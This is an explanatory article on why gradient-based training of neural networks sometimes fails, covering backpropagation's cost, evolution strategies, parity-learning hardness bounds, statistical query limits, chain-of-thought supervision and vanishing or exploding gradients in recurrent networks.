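# When gradients fail in training neural networks, and evolution strategies as a substitute

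## What does backpropagation do, and what can replace it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of multiplications and additions to produce an answer. Training means finding weights that produce good answers, as measured by the loss, a single number that is small when the network's outputs are close to the right ones and large when they are far off. In almost all training, a program computes how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. These rates of change are called derivatives, and the algorithm that computes them is backpropagation. It takes so little compute that for most problems no other method comes close. For some problems, though, the derivatives are useless, and for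 others they don't exist. Evolution strategies, a family of methods from 1960s Berlin, don't need derivatives. They change the weights at random, score the changed networks, and move the weights towards the changes that helped.

The gradient is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each weight, so a network with d weights has a gradient of d numbers. The loss can be pictured as the height at each point on a d-dimensional map, where the weights give the position. This surface is called the loss landscape, and the gradient gives the direction of steepest ascent at the current position. Gradient descent steps the opposite way by subtracting from each weight its derivative times a small number, the learning rate. Going through millions of training examples before every step would be wasteful, so practitioners compute the gradient on a small random batch of examples (a minibatch),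 take a step and draw another batch. Each minibatch gradient differs a little from the gradient over all the examples, but these errors average out to zero.

### The chain rule on two weights

The smallest network with layers has one number per layer. The input x gives a hidden value h = tanh(w₁x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped curve, and the output is y = w₂h. The loss is L = ½(y − t)², where t is the right answer. If x = 1, t = 1.5, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, working forward from the input gives h = 0.462, y = 0.924 and L = 0.166.

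Now go backwards. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is y − t = −0.576. The output is w₂ times h, so the chain rule gives

∂L/∂w₂ = (y − t) · h = −0.266

∂L/∂h = (y − t) · w₂ = −1.152

The second of these is the one to carry down to the layer below. The slope of tanh at this point is 1 − h² = 0.786, hence

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h · (1 − h²) · x = −0.906

Both derivatives are negative, so both weights should go up. With a learning rate of 0.1 they become 0.591 and 2.027, and the loss drops from 0.166 to 0.090.

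A real network has thousands of numbers per layer, so the bookkeeping is longer, but the procedure is the same. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described it as a forward pass and a backward pass, and made it famous. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) traces the general technique, reverse-mode automatic differentiation, to earlier work by Seppo Linnainmaa in 1970 and Paul Werbos in 1974, with roots in the control theory of the 1960s.

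### What a gradient costs

The obvious way to get a gradient is the method of finite differences, which raises each weight in turn by a small amount, runs the network, and compares the loss with that of the unchanged network. Dividing the change in loss by the change in the weight gives the slope for that weight. On the toy network, raising w₁ from 0.5 to 0.51 gives a slope of −0.889, where the true slope is −0.906. A smaller increase reduces the error until rounding in the computer's arithmetic takes over. Baydin and colleagues think the inaccuracy matters little for neural networks, which tolerate a good deal of it. But the number of runs rules the method out, since a network with d weights needs d + 1 of them.

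Backpropagation takes only a few times as much arithmetic as a forward run of the network, however large d is. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the optimization theorist Yurii Nesterov's work, explains why. The network can be written as a list of elementary operations, each with only a few inputs. The backward sweep visits each link between an operation and its inputs once and does a small, fixed amount of work there, so the total is at most a constant times the arithmetic of the forward run. For example, if the function is the product of d numbers, the derivative for each number is the product of all the others. Computing these derivatives separately takes on the order of d² multiplications, but the backward sweep takes only about d because it reuses the factors they share.

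The size of the constant depends on what one counts. Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, cite a bound of 5 for programs built from additions and multiplications, including the computation of the function value. Baydin and colleagues give a guaranteed bound of under 6 and a typical figure of 2 to 3. Matrix multiplications take up most of a large network's running time. For these, an appendix to *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on large models for Earth observation, counts two operations per weight in the forward pass (a multiplication and an addition) and four in the backward pass: two to carry the derivative down to the layer below and two to compute the weight's own derivative. The total of six operations per weight is equivalent to three forward passes.

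For a network with one million weights and a single training example, a forward pass takes about 2 million operations, and backpropagation takes about 6 million, including the forward pass. Finite differences take 1,000,001 forward passes, or about 2 trillion operations, to compute a less accurate version of the same gradient. If a forward pass takes a millisecond, computing one gradient takes 3 milliseconds with backpropagation and nearly 17 minutes with finite differences. Ten thousand training steps would take half a minute with backpropagation and just under four months with finite differences.

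Reverse mode is much faster than finite differences even with relatively few variables. Baydin and colleagues timed both methods on a standard test function from chemistry. With 50 variables, finite differences took about 29 times as long as evaluating the function, while reverse mode took about twice as long, nearly the same ratio as with 8 variables. Gasnikov and colleagues point out that a function value is one number, while a gradient provides d numbers for roughly the same amount of computation. Methods that use only scores give up this advantage.

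### What backpropagation needs

The backward sweep uses values from the forward pass. In the toy example, h appears in both derivatives, so the computer has to keep it. In a deep network, it has to keep every layer's outputs (the activations) until the sweep reaches that layer. Gasnikov and colleagues identify this memory use as the bottleneck in training large networks. Engineers can reduce it by discarding some activations and recomputing them later, which takes extra arithmetic.

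Backpropagation also needs a differentiable path from the weights to the loss. Kinks in the path are mostly harmless. The popular ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, has no derivative at zero, so software picks a value there. Kakade and Lee showed that this can produce a wrong slope. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the standard software libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch returned 0 at x = 0. Most practitioners ignore this, since a network seldom lands exactly on a kink. A missing path is far more serious. If the score comes from a physical measurement or somebody else's simulation program, the backward sweep has no list of operations to run through, as Gasnikov and colleagues point out.

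Reinforcement learning is the field where this happens all the time. In it a network, the policy, chooses actions in some environment, such as a game or a robot's surroundings, and receives rewards. The reward depends on the weights only by way of the actions and whatever the environment does in response, and nobody can differentiate a chess opponent. The standard way out is the policy gradient. Let the policy choose at random, taking action a with probability p(a), and let R(a) be the reward that follows. The average reward is the sum over actions of p(a)R(a). Its gradient is the sum of R(a)∇p(a), where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights, and since ∇p = p∇log p, this equals

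Σ p(a) · R(a) · ∇log p(a)

which is an average over actions that the policy itself takes. So one can let the policy act, multiply each reward by ∇log p(a), and average. Backpropagation supplies ∇log p(a), because the probabilities come out of the network, and nobody has to differentiate R. The method, REINFORCE, dates from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, the same Williams as in 1986. Its weakness is noise. *The Basics*, a chapter of a textbook on neuroevolution (the use of evolutionary search to find networks), compares a late and sparse reward to a bonus cheque at the end of the year: it may be hard to work out which of the year's actions made it so small.

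### Perturb, score, update

Evolution strategies began in June 1964, when students at the Technical University of Berlin were trying to adjust a jointed plate in a turbulent air flow, a system for which they had no formula. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) gives a first-hand history, because Hans-Paul Schwefel was one of the founders, along with Ingo Rechenberg. The method changed all the variables at once, at random and mostly by small amounts. It kept the change if the result was no worse and otherwise undid it. On the plate, this beat both a method that changed one variable at a time and a gradient-like method from numerical mathematics.

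The same two rules work on the toy network. At w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the loss is 0.166. A random change to 0.6 and 1.95 lowers it to 0.102, so we keep the change. A change to 0.4 and 2.05 would have raised the loss to 0.260, and we would have kept the original weights.

In his 1965 diploma thesis, Schwefel found that the search could get stuck when changes came in discrete steps, because every neighbouring setting was worse and the larger jumps that would have helped were rare. The remedy was to draw the changes from a Gaussian distribution. Rechenberg developed the first theory in his 1971 dissertation. On two model functions, the best size of random change was one at which roughly a fifth of the trials succeeded. Progress per trial was inversely proportional to the number of variables, so it would be very slow for a network with a million weights. Schwefel then moved from one trial at a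 time to a whole population of offspring, and in one version discarded the parents even when they were better than all their offspring. Beyer and Schwefel recall that colleagues found this ridiculous. One motive was that parallel computers could score all the offspring at the same time, though almost no expert in the 1970s expected to be able to buy such a machine before 2000.

A modern evolution strategy repeats three steps. It draws N candidate sets of weights from a search distribution, usually a Gaussian centred on the current weights, with a standard deviation sigma called the perturbation scale. It runs each candidate and records its fitness, a score to maximise (the reward, or the loss with its sign flipped). It then shifts the distribution towards the candidates that did well. The crudest version in *The Basics* moves the centre to the single best candidate, while better ones combine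 the scores of many. The method uses only forward passes, so it doesn't need to store activations, and the fitness need not be differentiable.

Two other schools developed in the United States at about the same time. Lawrence Fogel worked on evolutionary programming in San Diego, and John Holland developed genetic algorithms in Ann Arbor. Genetic algorithms keep the best members of a population and breed new ones by mutation and by crossover, in which a child takes some of its numbers from one parent and some from the other. In Germany, Schwefel had looked in 1975 at search distributions that stretch and tilt to fit the landscape, but computers were then too weak for them. Nikolaus Hansen's CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which took its standard form in 2001, learns the shape of the distribution from the candidates that succeed, and it became one of the most popular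 gradient-free optimizers. Work on sizable neural networks came later. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI presented a plain evolution strategy as an alternative to reinforcement learning that is easy to spread over thousands of machines.

### How a gradient can fail

"The gradient doesn't work" can mean at least four different things, and a method that cures one of them may do nothing for another.

1. The gradient is uninformative. It exists and is easy to compute, but it comes out nearly the same whatever the right answer is. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, asked networks to learn whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of input bits is odd or even. At around 30 bits, training got no further than guessing.
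2. The gradient is zero or undefined. Count the correct answers on a test and nudge one weight very slightly: the count almost certainly stays the same, so the slope is zero. On the rare occasions when the count does change, it jumps, and there is no slope at all.
3. The gradient is badly scaled. Suppose the loss is ½(100a² + b²) for two weights a and b. A learning rate above 0.02 makes a overshoot further at every step, and a rate below 0.02 shrinks b by less than 2 per cent a step. In deep networks the derivatives for the early layers can also come out vastly smaller or larger than those for the late ones.
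4. The gradient is exact but has enormous variance. In a long simulation of a chaotic system, a tiny early difference grows until it decides everything that happens later. The derivative for any single run is correct, yet runs that start almost identically have huge derivatives of opposite sign, and averaging them into something usable can take an absurd number of runs.

Local minima seem to cause less trouble than many people expect. A local minimum here is a hollow in the error landscape that is not the lowest one, and gradient descent cannot climb out of it. Rumelhart and colleagues raised this concern in 1986 but reported that their networks "very rarely" got stuck in a hollow much worse than the best. This happened only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more opened paths around the barriers. *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization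 problems* (2014) found no evidence that local minima had slowed training in its experiments, and suggested bad scaling and noisy gradient estimates as likelier causes. The paper acknowledges that training may have succeeded in those cases because no such obstacle was in the way.

Bad local minima do exist. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed datasets that produce them. *The Basics* gives the example of a simulated two-legged walker stuck in one, and describes them as common in that field. But it is easy to blame local minima wrongly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried to train a network to recognize several images and combine the answers by a simple logical rule. Earlier researchers had seen training fail on a similar task and blamed local minima, but when Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the gradients, they found almost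 nothing but noise. A search method that is good at escaping local minima would not obviously have helped, since the network wasn't stuck in one.

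## When does the gradient carry no information about the target?

In the hidden parity task, the input is a random string of n bits, and the label depends on a hidden subset of the positions. The label is +1 if the subset holds an even number of ones and −1 if it holds an odd number. Each position is either in the subset or not, so there are 2ⁿ possible rules.

A gradient can be large and still carry no information about which rule is the right one, if it points in the same direction for every target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a limit on how much the gradient can differ from target to target.

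### The bound and its proof

Let H be the set of possible targets and |H| their number. For a target h in H, F_h(w) is the average loss over all inputs when the weights are w and h supplies the labels. Now hold the weights fixed, work out the gradient for every h in H, and measure how far these gradients scatter around their mean:

Var(w) = average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − mean gradient‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. This variance measures the signal, the part of the gradient that depends on the target. It is separate from the noise that comes from sampling minibatches.

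The theorem needs the targets to be orthogonal: for any two different ones, the product h(x)h′(x) must average to zero over the inputs. It also needs the average of h(x)² to be at most 1, which holds for any label of ±1. Write p(x) for the network's output, g(x) for the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, and G(w)² for an upper limit on the average of ‖g(x)‖². Then

Var(w) ≤ G(w)² / |H|

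For the squared loss ½(p(x) − h(x))² the proof takes four steps, with E standing for the average over inputs.

1. By the chain rule, ∇F_h(w) = E[(p(x) − h(x)) g(x)] = E[p(x)g(x)] − E[h(x)g(x)]. Only the last term depends on the target.
2. A set of vectors scatters less around its own mean than around any other fixed point. Measuring from E[p(x)g(x)] can therefore only overstate the variance, and it gives Var(w) ≤ the average over h of ‖E[h(x)g(x)]‖².
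3. Pick one weight, number j. Its entry g_j(x) is a function of the input, and E[h(x)g_j(x)] is the correlation of that function with the target h. Orthogonal targets behave like perpendicular axes, and the correlations are the coordinates of g_j along them. By Pythagoras, the squares of all these coordinates add up to at most E[g_j(x)²].
4. The average over |H| targets is the sum divided by |H|, so it is at most E[g_j(x)²]/|H|. Adding up over all the weights gives G(w)²/|H|.

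The key step in the proof is the Pythagorean theorem, which implies that a derivative can correlate strongly with a few orthogonal targets but not noticeably with a billion of them at once. Depth and width affect the bound only through G, so using a bigger network doesn't avoid the problem. The same proof covers the usual classification losses, because their gradient also splits into a part that doesn't depend on h and a part in which h appears only as a factor.

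Parities are orthogonal. Multiply the labels that two different subsets give to the same string. A position that lies in both subsets counts twice and drops out, which leaves the parity of the positions in exactly one of them. There is at least one such position, its bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and so the product is +1 half the time and −1 the other half. With two bits there are four parities:

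| Input | Neither bit counts | First bit counts | Second bit counts | Both count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 01 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Multiply any two of the label columns row by row, add up the results, and the total is zero.

With 30 bits there are 2³⁰ targets, about 1.07 billion. The variance is at most G²/2³⁰, so the typical size of the signal, which is the square root of the variance, is at most about 0.00003G. A minibatch of B examples has a random error of around G/√B. Reducing that error to the size of the signal would take about a billion examples per step, as many as there are different inputs.

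### The parity experiment

The network in the experiment had one hidden layer, with ten ReLU units per input bit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that slightly more than 1.5 units per input bit are enough to represent any parity, so the network could represent the target. They randomly chose which bits determined the parity and trained with the hinge loss, a standard loss for binary classification. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs grew longer, and training stalled at 30 bits.

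The theorem concerns one fixed setting of the weights, while training passes through thousands. Ohad Shamir extended the result to whole training runs in 2016, and *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) restates his argument for general targets. Suppose the algorithm receives each gradient with an error of up to δ. Whenever the true gradient is within δ of the mean over all targets, the error can be such that the algorithm receives the mean instead, which contains no information about h. If the variance is at most δ³ everywhere, the chance that the true gradient is more than δ from the mean at a given step is at most δ, so the algorithm is likely to learn nothing for about 1/δ steps.

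For 30 bits and G = 1, δ is about a thousandth. With probability one half, the guarantee covers about 500 steps when gradients are wrong by up to a thousandth. For 90 bits, it covers about 500 million steps with errors of up to a billionth. The theorem is therefore very strong for long strings, but it doesn't by itself predict that training will stall at 30 bits.

Local minima are not needed to explain the failure either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all n bits in a tree-shaped model in which each node combines two inputs. In this model, a downhill path always exists, and no false minimum of the kind the theorem covers blocks it. But from one half-learned state, every such path has order at least n/2, so the descent starts out extremely flat.

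### Learning from the final answer only

In the image task of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, each 28-by-28-pixel picture shows one straight line that slopes either up or down, and the slope is labeled +1 or −1. The network receives k pictures and must output the parity of the slopes, which is the product of the k labels. A small convolutional network turns each picture into a score, and a second network combines the scores.

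End-to-end training used only the final parity, while decomposed training also gave the first network the slope of every picture. End-to-end training worked for one and two pictures but failed completely with three or more, even with 20,000 steps. Decomposed training had only 2,500 steps and quickly reached a good solution for every number of pictures tested. Recognizing a slope is easy, and so is computing the parity of three known bits, but end-to-end training failed to learn the two together even though it was optimizing the right objective.

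For an idealized version with Gaussian inputs, they proved that the variance of the gradient is at most G² times a constant multiple of (√(k log m / m))ᵏ, where m is the number of pixels and k is the number of pictures. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound for 784 pixels is about 0.09 G² for one picture, 0.02 G² for two and 0.004 G² for three. The bound falls steeply, but 0.004 is still much larger than 2⁻³⁰, and real pictures of lines are not Gaussian noise.

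So they also measured the signal in the actual experiment. For each example, multiply the label h by g, the gradient of the network's output. The average of these products is the useful part of the gradient, and their scatter from example to example is the noise:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖E[hg]‖² / E‖hg − E[hg]‖²

Here the target stays fixed and the randomness comes from the data, so the ratio can be estimated by sampling examples. It was estimated this way for the last layer of the picture network before any training. With three or more pictures, the ratio for end-to-end training was so small that sampling noise and rounding error could hide the signal completely. The measurement covers only the starting point, but a network that gets no usable signal there is unlikely to improve.

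Intermediate labels can also help by making the gradient less noisy. In a made-up investment task, a network reads a news item and divides money among k stocks, only one of which the news favours. The network can be trained on the later gains of all k stocks or on a label that names the favoured stock. The two gradients have the same average, but the one from the gains is roughly k times as noisy at the start. For large k, training on the gains could not catch up in reasonable time.

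### Waves and ciphers

Parity is a special case of a wider family of targets, since it can be computed by adding up the relevant bits and applying a function that alternates between +1 and −1. Shamir's 2016 theorem covers any target that applies a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of the inputs. If the inputs come from a smooth distribution such as a Gaussian and the loss is squared error, the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs and with the length of the weight vector, which sets how fast the function oscillates. When the target oscillates quickly, a network that is slightly off is right as often as it is wrong, so the errors cancel and no direction looks better than another.

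Takhanov's bound from 2025 drops the requirement that targets be orthogonal. It asks instead for near pairwise independence: for a randomly chosen target, the labels of two different inputs should look almost like two independent draws. The bound then has the form

variance ≲ (regularity of the network and loss) × (ε + √c)

where ε measures how far the targets are from pairwise independence and c is the probability that two random inputs coincide. It holds for a much wider class of losses than Shamir's. The price is a weaker result for periodic targets, where the variance falls only as 1/R², with R the typical size of the hidden weights. Takhanov leaves open whether this slower rate is real or comes from the method of proof.

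The bound also applies to Learning with Errors, the problem behind recently standardized encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. An attacker sees random vectors of whole numbers and the dot product of each with a secret vector, taken modulo q with a little noise added. For typical values of q around 2¹⁰ and a secret with 544 entries, the bound contains a factor of about 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. A neural network trained directly on this data therefore gets no information about the secret from its gradients.

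Whether a gradient is informative depends on the inputs as well as the target. If the attacker can obtain inputs whose entries all lie between 0 and a − 1, the factor becomes roughly q·a^(−n/2), where n is now the number of entries, so a smaller a allows a larger signal. Takhanov reprints results from an earlier attack on secrets with 50 entries. The attack recovered the whole secret when inputs were confined to 40 per cent of the full range, and around 80 per cent of the secret when they were confined to 65 per cent. A larger upper bound doesn't guarantee a larger signal, but these results are consistent with one.

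### Averages against single examples

The parity problem is easy to solve with linear algebra. Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. If the string 1011 has an odd label, then s₁ + s₃ + s₄ must be odd, which is a linear equation modulo 2. A few dozen labelled 30-bit strings normally give enough equations to determine every sᵢ, and Gaussian elimination solves them almost instantly. The gradient loses this information because it averages over the strings.

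Michael Kearns made this precise in 1998 with statistical queries. A statistical query algorithm chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of that function over the data, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples. Kearns proved that any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity. In the version by Avrim Blum and others, as described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), learning arbitrary parities takes either exponentially many queries or an exponentially small τ. The gradient of the average loss is a list of such averages, and Vitaly Feldman, Cristóbal Guzmán and Santosh Vempala showed in 2015 that methods using approximate gradients fit this framework. A fitness averaged over the data is also a statistical query, which bears on whether gradient-free methods can avoid this limit.

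Feldman and others also tied the error to a sample size, so a limit on queries can be expressed in terms of data. In their version, which *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) uses, the answer is about as accurate as an average over a given number of examples. With 10,000 examples and a true average of one half, the permitted error is 0.005.

Real training doesn't quite fit this framework. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) argued that a nearly constant gradient doesn't prove that learning will fail, since the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) then proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on one example at a time can learn parities if the network's starting weights make training carry out an ordinary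 algorithm step by step. They also proved that gradient descent on the average loss can't learn parities with any network of reasonable size once the gradients contain even exponentially small noise.

In between, the outcome depends on the batch size b and the rounding error ρ of the gradient. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that if b times ρ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. For a batch of 1,000, that takes about 13 bits of precision. If b is well above log(n)/ρ², SGD is no more powerful than statistical query algorithms. *On (not) learning the Möbius function* (2026), which studies another hard target, from number theory, similarly classifies noisy gradient descent with clipped gradients as a statistical query method, but not SGD with a batch of one.

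These constructions limit what a proof can claim, but nobody trains such networks, and ordinary ones do fail on parity. Two recent papers try to explain that failure directly.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, point out that statistical query bounds show only that, for each algorithm, some parity is hard. In practice, standard networks struggle even with the parity of all the bits, where there is no unknown subset to find. They proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, started from Gaussian weights and trained on the average loss with Gaussian noise added at each step, learns exponentially little about any fixed large parity. With 1,000 hidden units, 3,000 input bits, noise of size one and a million steps, the theorem applies only to subsets of about 2,200 bits or more. The difficulty also depends on the network. Shalev-Shwartz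 and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time, can learn the parity of all the bits.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, studied plain SGD on single examples, without the artificial noise. Each step changes the first layer by a multiple of the current input. If the signal is weak, these changes add up to something like a random walk, which in many dimensions almost never lines up with the few directions the target depends on. For periodic targets, they proved that ordinary two-layer networks need a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial in the input dimension. They also list problems, such as some forms of sparse prediction, where statistical query bounds overstate the difficulty for SGD. Those bounds agree with experiments for parity with standard networks,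 but they are better evidence about learning from averages than about SGD in general.

Parity is hard to learn by any known method when a fixed fraction of the labels are flipped at random. Gaussian elimination no longer works, and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives the best known running time as 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than exponential. Replacing the gradient is therefore unlikely to help much when labels are noisy in this way.

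### Sparse parities and hidden progress

The gradient can carry a stronger signal if the hidden subset is known to be small. There are 27,405 ways to choose 4 positions out of 30, so the theorem allows a typical signal of up to 0.6 per cent of G, about 200 times as much as for an arbitrary subset. Ordinary training can learn from this signal. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. For every combination of network, batch size, loss and starting distribution, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials.

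The number of steps SGD needed grew roughly as n^O(k) when k of the n input bits were relevant. Statistical query algorithms need on the order of n^k queries when the answers have a constant level of noise, so SGD came close to the limit for this type of method. The exponent increased on larger problems.

Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing for most of training and then rose sharply. Barak and colleagues found good evidence that this was not a blind search eventually succeeding by luck. A blind search would sometimes succeed early, but none did in a million runs. The time to success also depended mostly on the initial weights and very little on which examples the network saw.

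Their explanation starts from a single ReLU unit with all weights equal to 1 and inputs written as ±1. The unit is active when at least half of the inputs are +1, so it computes a majority vote. The derivative for weight i is, up to sign, the correlation between this vote and the product of the label and input i. If input i belongs to the hidden subset, it cancels out of the product and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. A majority vote correlates slightly better with the shorter parity, so the relevant weights get slightly larger derivatives. The difference is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it.

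SGD amplifies this small difference step by step. The growth is visible in the largest change in any weight since the start of training, but not in the loss. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) builds on this account by measuring a network's effective width, the diversity of its internal features, which limits both what the network can express and how much information its gradients can carry.

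### Supplying the intermediate steps

Large parities become learnable if the training data include the intermediate steps. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example with 8 input bits, 4 of which count. The first steps compute the parities of two pairs of relevant bits, and the last computes the parity of those two results, so every step is a parity of only two values. Among 30 bits there are 435 possible pairs, so the variance bound allows a signal of about 5 per cent of G at such a step, compared with 0.003 per cent for an arbitrary parity of 30 bits.

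In transformers, the networks behind language models, these steps are a chain of thought, the intermediate results that the model writes out before its answer. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn hidden parities efficiently when the training data contain such chains. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proved that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer with chain of thought to find the parity of a whole string. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derived a far better learning bound for that task with chain of thought than without it.

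*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) tested small transformers on the parity of strings of 8 to 256 bits. Models trained with a chain scored 100 per cent at every length, but about 50 per cent when the experimenters erased the chain. Models trained on the final answer alone scored 66 per cent at 8 bits and 50 per cent at greater lengths. A third group wrote no chain but was trained with the running parity as a target at every position. These models solved the task in 15 of 18 runs. So the network could compute parity without writing anything down, but training on the final answer alone did not give it a usable signal.

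Training can also remove the written steps afterwards. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity with the full chain, then learn to give the answer directly as training gradually shortens the chain. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses partial solutions for a similar purpose. Its task is a sequence of three-bit parities, where each parity includes the previous result. Revealing that result leaves a parity of two unknown positions, which takes far fewer examples to learn.

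All of these remedies need someone who can supply the intermediate steps. This is easy for the parity of a whole string, because anyone can keep a running count. For the parity of a hidden subset, the intermediate labels reveal which positions matter, so whoever writes them must already know the subset. The slope labels in the picture experiment required less prior knowledge, since a person could have provided them by looking at each picture, without knowing how the final answer depended on them.

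## Why do gradients vanish, explode or become badly scaled?

In the parity tasks, the gradient carries almost no information about the target. Many other tasks produce a useful error at the output, but backpropagation multiplies that error by one factor per layer on the way to the early weights. The signal shrinks to almost nothing if most factors are below 1 and becomes enormous if most are above 1.

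### A long product of matrices

Recurrent networks show the problem most clearly because they apply the same weights over and over. Such a network reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, at every step. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the update

xₜ = Wσ(xₜ₋₁) + Vuₜ + b

where xₜ is the state after step t, uₜ is the input, W and V are matrices of weights, b is a list of constants, and σ is an S-shaped function applied to each number separately. The Jacobian of a step, Jₜ, is the matrix of derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. Here it is W times a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ. By the chain rule, the influence of the state at step k on the state at a later step t is

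∂xₜ/∂xₖ = Jₜ Jₜ₋₁ ⋯ Jₖ₊₁

An ordinary deep network gives the same kind of product, with a different W for each layer.

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can multiply a vector's length. If this value is s for W, and the slope of σ never exceeds γ, one step multiplies the length of the error signal by at most sγ. Over t − k steps the factor is at most (sγ)^(t−k), which shrinks exponentially if sγ is below 1. Pascanu and colleagues state this condition in terms of the largest eigenvalue of W, but the proof requires the largest singular value, since a matrix with small eigenvalues can still stretch some vectors.

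The value of γ is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With s = 1, twenty sigmoid layers multiply the signal by at most 0.25²⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³. The factor is usually even smaller, because the sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 only at its midpoint. At an input of 5, it is nearly flat, or saturated. Its slope there is about 0.0066, and twenty such slopes multiply to about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

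In a recurrent network, multiplying the gradient by 0.9 at each step leaves 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027 of it after 100 steps, while multiplying it by 1.1 makes it 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800 times larger. Both can happen at once. If every step stretches one direction by 1.1 and shrinks another by 0.9, their scales differ by a factor of about 520 million after 100 steps. Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, measured this ratio of largest to smallest singular value in networks of 80 units and found that it grew exponentially with the number of steps. Standard floating-point precision was too low for the measurement, so Engelken used 256 bits per number.

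In a recurrent network, the gradient contributions from distant time steps can vanish even when the total gradient is a normal size. The total is a sum of contributions from every earlier step, and the recent ones pass through only a few Jacobians. The network therefore learns from recent inputs but not from distant ones.

Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi gave a derivation for a single unit in 1994, and Pascanu and colleagues extended it to whole layers.

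### Keeping the product near one

A linear unit with xₜ = wxₜ₋₁ and a starting state of 0.5 has the state 0.5w⁵⁰ after 50 steps. The derivative of that state with respect to w is 25w⁴⁹, which is about 0.14 at w = 0.9 and about 2,700 at w = 1.1. The second derivative grows too, so the loss landscape has a nearly flat region beside a steep wall. A normal gradient step at the wall moves the weights far away and can undo much of the earlier training.

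Gradient clipping limits the size of exploding gradients. If the gradient's length exceeds a chosen threshold, the program scales it down to the threshold and keeps its direction. Pascanu and colleagues found that clipping lowered the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character on a standard task of predicting the next character of English text.

Clipping can't restore an error signal that has vanished. In another task, Pascanu and colleagues gave a network a long sequence that had an A or a B near the start and again in the middle, and the network had to report their order at the end. Training failed on sequences longer than 20 steps, with or without clipping. The researchers then added a penalty for any change in the size of the error signal as it travelled back through time. With both clipping and the penalty, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

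Changing the network has been a more lasting fix. The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, has memory units that feed their value back to themselves with a weight fixed at 1, so the product along this path over 100 steps is 1¹⁰⁰ = 1. Learned gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves the units. The gradient can still explode along other paths.

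Residual connections similarly help keep gradients from vanishing or exploding in deep networks. A residual layer outputs x + f(x) instead of f(x), so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of f. If the Jacobian of f multiplies the length of any vector by at most 0.01, then 100 such layers multiply the length of the gradient by a factor between 0.37 and 2.7.

Initialization and normalization also help. For a layer with n inputs, drawing the starting weights with variance 1/n keeps a typical signal at about the same length before it reaches σ. But Engelken points out that good starting weights don't usually keep gradients stable once training has changed the weights. Normalization layers shift and rescale the numbers inside the network throughout training, which keeps them away from the flat ends of σ. Engelken's method adds a loss term that pushes the average growth rate per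 step towards zero. Using it for short episodes was enough to improve training noticeably.

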